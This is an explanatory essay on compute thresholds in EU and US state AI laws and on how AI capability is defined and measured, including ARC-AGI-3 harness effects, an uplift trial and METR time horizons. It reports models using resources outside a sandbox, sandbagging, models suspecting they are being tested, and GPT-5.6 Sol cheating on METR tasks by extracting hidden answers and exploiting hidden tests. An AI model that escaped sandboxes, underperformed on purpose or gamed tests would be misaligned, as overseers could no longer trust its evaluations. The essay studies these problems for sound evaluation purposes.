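The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed took a different approach. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This condition excluded small distilled models, and nobody had to add the original model's training operations to the distilled model's. The legislature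 removed the provision in 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

### Discarded runs and shared base models

The Commission doesn't discuss training steps that are lost when a run crashes. Those steps contribute nothing to the final model, so they probably don't count under the Commission's general rule. But a developer that calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by time and utilisation will include them unless it subtracts them.

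A harder case is a developer who trains several versions and keeps the best. Suppose Cedar's reinforcement-learning entry consisted of five separate runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP each, and Cedar released the best of the five models. Counting only the run that produced it gives a total of 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all five gives 1.05 × 10²⁵. The other four runs resemble the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, which count because the developer needed them to select the good ones, but they also resemble failed experiments, which don't count. They seem to count if Cedar ran all five in order to pick one, and not to count if it was trying out methods and learned something it used later, though its records might be identical in both cases.

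The same arithmetic applies when a company builds several products on one *base model*, the model as it stands after pre-training. Suppose Cedar used its 1.5 × 10²⁴ to turn one base model into a chatbot, a programming assistant and a medical assistant, with 5 × 10²³ for each. Each product's total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, but the total for all three together would be 1.05 × 10²⁵. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, which suggests adding up the branches. But its general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the medical assistant contributed nothing to the programming assistant's. The guidelines contain no example of this kind. Counting each branch separately fits the purpose of the threshold better, because no Cedar product benefits from all three rounds of additional training.

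### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own duties, in principle, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission says it set this limit as a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same additional data takes more operations for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach one-third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

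A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must instead use one-third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. As a result, a company can count as a provider only because it lacks the original figure. For example, a company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ to train is below the limit of 10²⁵ that applies if it knows the original figure, but above the limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ that applies if it doesn't. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for that class.

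The rule also seems to leave a gap for models just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company modifies it with another 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 31 per cent of the original, the modified model's training compute totals 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the second company isn't a provider under the one-third rule, and the first company's own total is still below the threshold, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission. Since the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if the model had changed enough.

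### The American thresholds

Three US states have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and define the total in almost the same words. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment removed a condition that training cost more than $100 million and, according to Cooley, took its definition of a frontier model almost verbatim from California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 2027 and publish safety frameworks from 2028.

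The Illinois law and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes California's total as cumulative, covering initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications.

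| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named in the Act's recital, but the general rule covers it | Named in the New York and Illinois definitions |
| Synthetic data | Named in the recital | Not named in the New York or Illinois definitions |
| Legal effect | Presumption that the provider can contest | Part of the definition of a frontier model |

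Some chips can do arithmetic on integers, which takes less circuitry than floating-point arithmetic. A developer who trained a model entirely with integer operations would have to count them in New York and Illinois. In the EU, the developer could argue that it had performed no floating-point operations. The Commission's rule on numerical precision doesn't cover integers.

Whether synthetic data counts can determine whether a company's total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. If every entry in Cedar's ledger were ten times larger, the company would have used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. By the European rule, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶. In New York and Illinois, the entries that the definitions plainly cover, pre-training and reinforcement learning, would total 8.5 × 10²⁵, which is below 10²⁶. A state could argue that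 producing the training text was part of "computing for the original training run", but this is a strained reading when the company made the text months earlier with a different model. For reinforcement learning, the American wording is clearer than the European. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes writing the attempts, because reinforcement learning requires them.

None of the three state definitions contains a one-third rule for modifications. If a start-up spends 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning another company's model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ to train, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the result appears to be a frontier model. In the EU, the same modification would be far too small to make the start-up a provider, because it used only about 11 per cent as much compute as the original training. Whether the start-up becomes a "frontier developer" in the United States is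 uncertain. New York's definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The start-up itself used only a tenth of that amount, but the threshold expressly includes the original run. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The heaviest duties would not apply to a small company, because all three states reserve them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

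New York may be the first of these states to settle such questions. Cooley notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act and that California's law gives no regulator similar power. For now, the boundary affects few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A federal executive order has also set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. The order contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the regime covers.

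## What is meant by an AI system's capability

The EU uses training compute to identify models that probably have "high-impact capabilities". Evaluators can also test for capabilities directly, but a model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the test did not bring the ability out.

Suppose Birch's model gets 20 out of 100 chemistry questions right. The marking program accepts only a single letter, and an engineer notices that the model has been answering in full sentences. She changes the instructions, and the model gets 75 right. Its parameters haven't changed, so it seems natural to say that it already had the ability when it scored 20.

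Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to false-belief tests, which require the test-taker to work out what a mistaken person believes. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

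*Elicitation* means bringing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Sometimes a direct request is enough. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) classes one kind of answer as learned but not normally expressed. When researchers explicitly asked three models for this kind of answer, the models produced it in 80 to 87 per cent of trials. There were only 90 such trials, and the paper describes them as exploratory.

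### Success when the model tries

According to one philosophical account from the early twentieth century, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to AI.

They begin with a simpler account, which they think most machine-learning researchers hold. On this account, a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions. These include the prompt, the method for choosing each output token, and any software around the model. This account gives the right answer for Birch. Reliability matters because a program that picks every token at random could produce any correct answer by luck.

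A system can succeed reliably on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who perfectly separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has memorised the labels of those particular vases. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

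Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries to do X. They say a model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, and they don't claim that models have intentions. An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to add by changing a number in the question from 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by changing "What is" to "What is the sum of", which shouldn't. The evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate on the rest.

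If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right, its performance is 54 per cent, but it succeeds on 90 per cent of the questions it tries. The second figure may overstate the model's capability if it refused the hardest questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any model that tries only a narrow range of questions. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text should change the answer.

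### Models that refuse or underperform deliberately

Companies train models on human preferences partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its capabilities intact. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the refusals and that suitable prompts get around them.

A model's *propensity* is how often it does something, and this can fall while its capabilities grow. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in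 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a reduced ability to escape.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In principle, the conditional analysis handles this well. If a model can add but gives wrong answers so that evaluators will underestimate it, it isn't trying to add, so its failures don't show that it can't.

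The practical test does worse. Suppose the model always gives an answer that is one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying, and the evaluator records failed attempts at addition. Somebody would soon notice this pattern, but a model that copied the typical mistakes of a weaker model would be much harder to catch. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, and may have to examine the computation inside the model.

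Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that they may recognise tests more often. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in the two, though the suspicion itself isn't evidence of sandbagging.

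A model that never tries is a harder case for the theory. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. The same problem arises with a person under general anaesthetic, who might walk if she tried but can't try. One repair is to require that the system can take some action that would lead to the result. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring this, for a language model, by the probability that it produces the relevant output. Even a very low probability can matter to a company with many users, because at one in a million, 100 million requests would produce about 100 harmful answers.

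### Models that succeed only after training on the task

Suppose Alder's model can't write working programs in an obscure programming language, but can do so easily after fine-tuning on 200 examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model because its parameters have changed, so strictly speaking, the original model didn't succeed. But if the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training, they regard the fine-tuned model's success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of compute required could also measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

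People make a similar distinction about each other's abilities. Someone who would need two years of lessons to speak Finnish can't speak it now, but someone who grew up speaking it and needs a weekend to get used to it again probably can. There is no sharp line between these cases, so an evaluator has to choose where to draw one.

Without such a line, "would succeed if suitably fine-tuned" excludes very little, because enough training can teach a model many things. A checkable version might allow fine-tuning with up to 0.1 per cent of the original training compute, which for Alder is 6 × 10²² FLOP, and then test the model on tasks that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The right limit depends on the purpose. An ability that only fine-tuning brings out is of little use to a customer who can't change the parameters, but it should matter a great deal to a regulator assessing a model whose parameters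 anyone can download.

### What an operational definition has to specify

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a definition that evaluators can apply more directly. A model is capable of a task if its probability of solving the task within a fixed compute budget is above a chosen bound. The definition applies to each task separately, which avoids an ambiguity in average scores. A model that averages 80 per cent on 100 tasks might always solve 80 of them and never the other 20, or it might solve each task four times out of five.

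Capability also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a task has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. This may be a useful capability for a programmer who can check each attempt by running it, but it is much less useful to someone who has to act on the first answer.

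A complete definition has to settle at least these points:

| What to specify | Why it affects the result |
|---|---|
| System under test | A score for a model inside a larger program partly reflects that program |
| Harness | It controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see |
| Tools | A model that can run code may find by search an answer it couldn't reason out |
| Budget | A limit on tokens, time or money can end an attempt that would have succeeded |
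| Number of attempts | A 5 per cent chance on one attempt becomes 40 per cent over ten |
| Scoring rule | Partial credit and hints both raise scores |
| Required reliability | Half the time may be enough for suggesting code but not for flying an aircraft |

The *harness* is the software that manages a model's context, tools and attempts during a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* explains that, for tasks with many steps, the system under test is usually a model combined with a harness, because the harness's search strategy and error recovery contribute so much to the score. The form of the request also affects the score. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presents the same problems in two versions, one in which the model completes a piece of code and one in which it follows instructions, and the same model gets different scores on each.

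This capability claim covers every row of the table: "Birch's model of 1 March, in a named harness with a code interpreter and no internet access, has at least an 80 per cent chance of repairing each of these faults in one attempt costing at most $5, where a repair counts if it passes hidden tests." The wording is clumsy, but another laboratory could check the claim. Comparisons with people need the same care in stating test conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

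### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two main scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently a player uses actions relative to a human baseline, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. They aren't percentages of games solved. Humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set.

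The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra use features that OpenAI designed for it. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation by summarising it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting:

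| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in effort: ARC Prize obtained 62.7 per cent at max effort and 99.9 per cent at high. With both harnesses at max effort, the gap is still 35.9 points, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the headline scores. Effort matters more on the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, although low effort unexpectedly scores below no effort. On the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference, but scores there are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for one.

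An earlier OpenAI experiment helps to explain the gap. In July 2026, the company investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly on the benchmark. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support this explanation.

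The 62.7 per cent score measures how well Astra plays at max effort when it can carry forward only its own notes, under the same conditions as its competitors, so it partly measures skill at taking notes. The 99.9 per cent score measures how well Astra plays at high effort with the memory system that OpenAI built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. On the conditional analysis, the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, because a capability requires only one suitable set of background conditions.

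The choice is harder when comparing models. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another. ARC Prize also has a good reason for using a shared harness, because if every company uses its own, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better memory system. ARC Prize now reports labelled scores for both setups, which seems the right solution.

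Scores are easily repeated without their harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like gap is 55 points instead of 92.

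ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with its human baseline because the human testers had no code interpreter.

### Capability as help to people

All the definitions so far concern what a system can do, but people worried about misuse often want to know what somebody could do *with* it. This is *uplift*, which is how much better people do with access to a model than similar people do without it. Uplift can differ from what the model can do alone. A model that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it, and a model that answers expert questions may be of little help to a beginner.

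*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) measured uplift with a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025 without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

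The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved it. The difference is far from statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with language models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with language models and 18.8 per cent without. At the observed rates, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

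Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that access to a language model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

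The same kinds of models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the trial tested a different system, consisting of a model, a beginner and a laboratory. The beginners had to elicit the models' capabilities themselves, after four hours of training. Two-fifths of those with language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But the models themselves also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

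An uplift figure also depends on what resources the control group can use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the same models might have made a bigger difference to people without access to YouTube. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it.

### Thresholds defined by harm

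Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that define some capabilities by the harm they could lead to. Anthropic's framework has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. For CB-2, the concern is that a well-resourced team could use a model in place of extremely specialised experts.

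No one can test the CB-2 threshold directly, because that would mean trying to develop a new weapon. Anthropic instead uses proxy tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, to test whether the model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. People run some of these tasks, and a program scores others. The company then judges whether the results, taken together, show the capability that the threshold describes.

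Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, based on its test results. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2. It also didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reasons that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce experts.

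This is a sensible argument for a negative verdict, because a model that lacks something essential to expert work can't replace the experts, however well it does elsewhere. But it holds only if the weaknesses belong to the model. If some of them come from the harness or the prompts, as most of Astra's low score did, a well-resourced team might remove them. The verdict for Opus 5.5 also relies on the earlier one for Mythos 5.1, so a mistake in the first assessment would carry over. Verdicts from different dates also don't always refer to the same threshold, since Anthropic's August 2026 risk report updated the threshold for novel weapons.

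A company can act on a threshold without being certain that a model has crossed it, but this caution also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards in the newer Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and that organisations that want to do such work with the underlying model have to apply for access to Mythos.

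## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in minutes and hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may finish in ten minutes, because the calculation does not include its own speed.

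### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 170 in the original study. According to Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, 66 were single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the longest, described in Gary Marcus's newsletter post *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that processes payments across currencies and time zones without counting any transaction twice. It takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

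Next, METR times software engineers on the tasks. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up after two hours. METR would leave out the fourth attempt, multiply the other three times and take the cube root, which gives 60 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

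METR then gives the AI system the same instructions, runs it several times on each task, and scores its answers with the same program.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. METR assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls by a fixed amount, β, each time the human time doubles:

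ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and H is its 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50 per cent. Software finds the values of β and H that best fit the system's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 16 variants of one problem count about as much as four separate problems.

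Suppose Alder's model has a time horizon of 120 minutes and a slope, β, of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the natural logarithm of the odds of success is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. This gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a success rate of 77 per cent. A 480-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the success rate is 23 per cent.

| Human time | Logarithm of the odds | Success rate |
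|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. For 80 per cent, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80 per cent horizon is 2.31 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the 80 per cent horizon would be 54 minutes, although the 50 per cent horizon would still be two hours.

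### What the human unit adds

A benchmark percentage means little to somebody who doesn't know the tasks, and it stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but they can't compare its scores with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody has built a benchmark easy enough to measure GPT-2's abilities (2019) and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tasks from different benchmarks on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency".

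This lets researchers draw a trend over many years. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Measuring tasks in human time is expensive, because researchers have to time people on every new set of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to avoid this by estimating each task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it, then converting difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already been timed on.

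Human time is a ratio scale, but measuring capability in human time doesn't make capability a ratio scale. Going from a horizon of one hour to four and going from four hours to sixteen aren't necessarily equal improvements, even though both quadruple the horizon.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by re-analysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together from the results. A task counts as difficult if even able systems tend to fail it. This let them estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

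The curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A small difference in success rate can produce a large difference in time horizon. In an invented example, Alder's model succeeds on 50 per cent of 4-minute tasks and 47 per cent of 25-minute tasks. Birch's model succeeds 3 percentage points more often at every length, so it reaches 50 per cent on the 25-minute tasks. Its horizon is more than six times as long, although it solves only three more tasks in every hundred.

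To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both new models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the difference was inconclusive for most individual systems. The largest gains were for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the line could bend again among tasks longer than those in the current set.

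Their statistical model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't involve minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the researchers' own corrected horizons do. METR's method may therefore be measuring general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes. If so, GPT-4's place on the chart is more trustworthy than the claim that it can do 4-minute tasks half the time.

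### Cheating and the top of the scale

METR can pin down a system's time horizon only if its task set includes tasks that the system usually fails. For the strongest systems, the set has few such tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

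With so few informative tasks, how they are scored can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

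| How METR counts an attempt that cheats | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals more than 18 months of progress.

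Harding and Sharadin's account of capability would support leaving out the cheating attempts, because a model that steals the answer isn't trying to do the task. But excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks and raised the upper end of the interval to nearly six years of full-time work. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, avoids this problem but treats Sol as unable to do tasks it might have done honestly. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for programming when it beat the test instead. The standard rule seems the best of the three for a customer, who needs the work done as asked, but its estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low for an evaluator worried about hidden abilities.

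METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The definition of a time horizon should therefore specify how cheating is scored, along with the harness and the set of tasks.

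### The people who set the times

Witkin's most serious objection is that the *baseliners*, the people whose times METR uses, are too small a group, all from one social circle, to represent software engineers as a whole. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the original study, it had 286 successful attempts on the 97 software tasks, or about three per task, and some people contributed to several tasks.

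He also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, which rewarded slowness. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, so the incentives didn't clearly favour slowness. If the hourly rate is $80 and baseliners take an average of five hours on a task, anyone who succeeds gets a bonus of half the hourly rate for each of those five hours, or $200, and the fastest gets a further $400. An engineer who spends two extra hours on the task earns $160 more in wages but may lose the $400. If she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of being fastest, that bonus is worth about $133 to her, so working slowly would still pay slightly better, unless she could spend the two hours on other paid work.

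Slow baseliners would distort the trend less than the individual horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time doesn't change. The trend is wrong only if the proportional error varies with task length. If METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but double what they should be for 16-hour tasks, a measured rise in the horizon from one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings when the actual rise was 8.9, so a measured doubling time of 4 months should have been about 4.4. If the 16-hour times are ten times too long, it should have been about 6 months.

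*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, re-analyses METR's data and reaches a similar conclusion. It includes the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which suggests that METR makes them too short by dropping failures. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could change the doubling time.

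METR accepts part of the criticism. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR understood that its times were those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour horizon could then correspond to as little as one hour of an expert's time. That would be much less impressive to a company deciding whether to delegate work to AI, since its employees already know their field.

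### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin mostly uses METR's own admissions to question how realistic the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes only when the system changes it. They also scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

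The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. It is still good evidence that tidy tasks make AI look more capable than it is. METR has since found more evidence of this. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the tests of a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. METR's original tasks measure only whether AI can pass an automatic test, not whether its work is acceptable.

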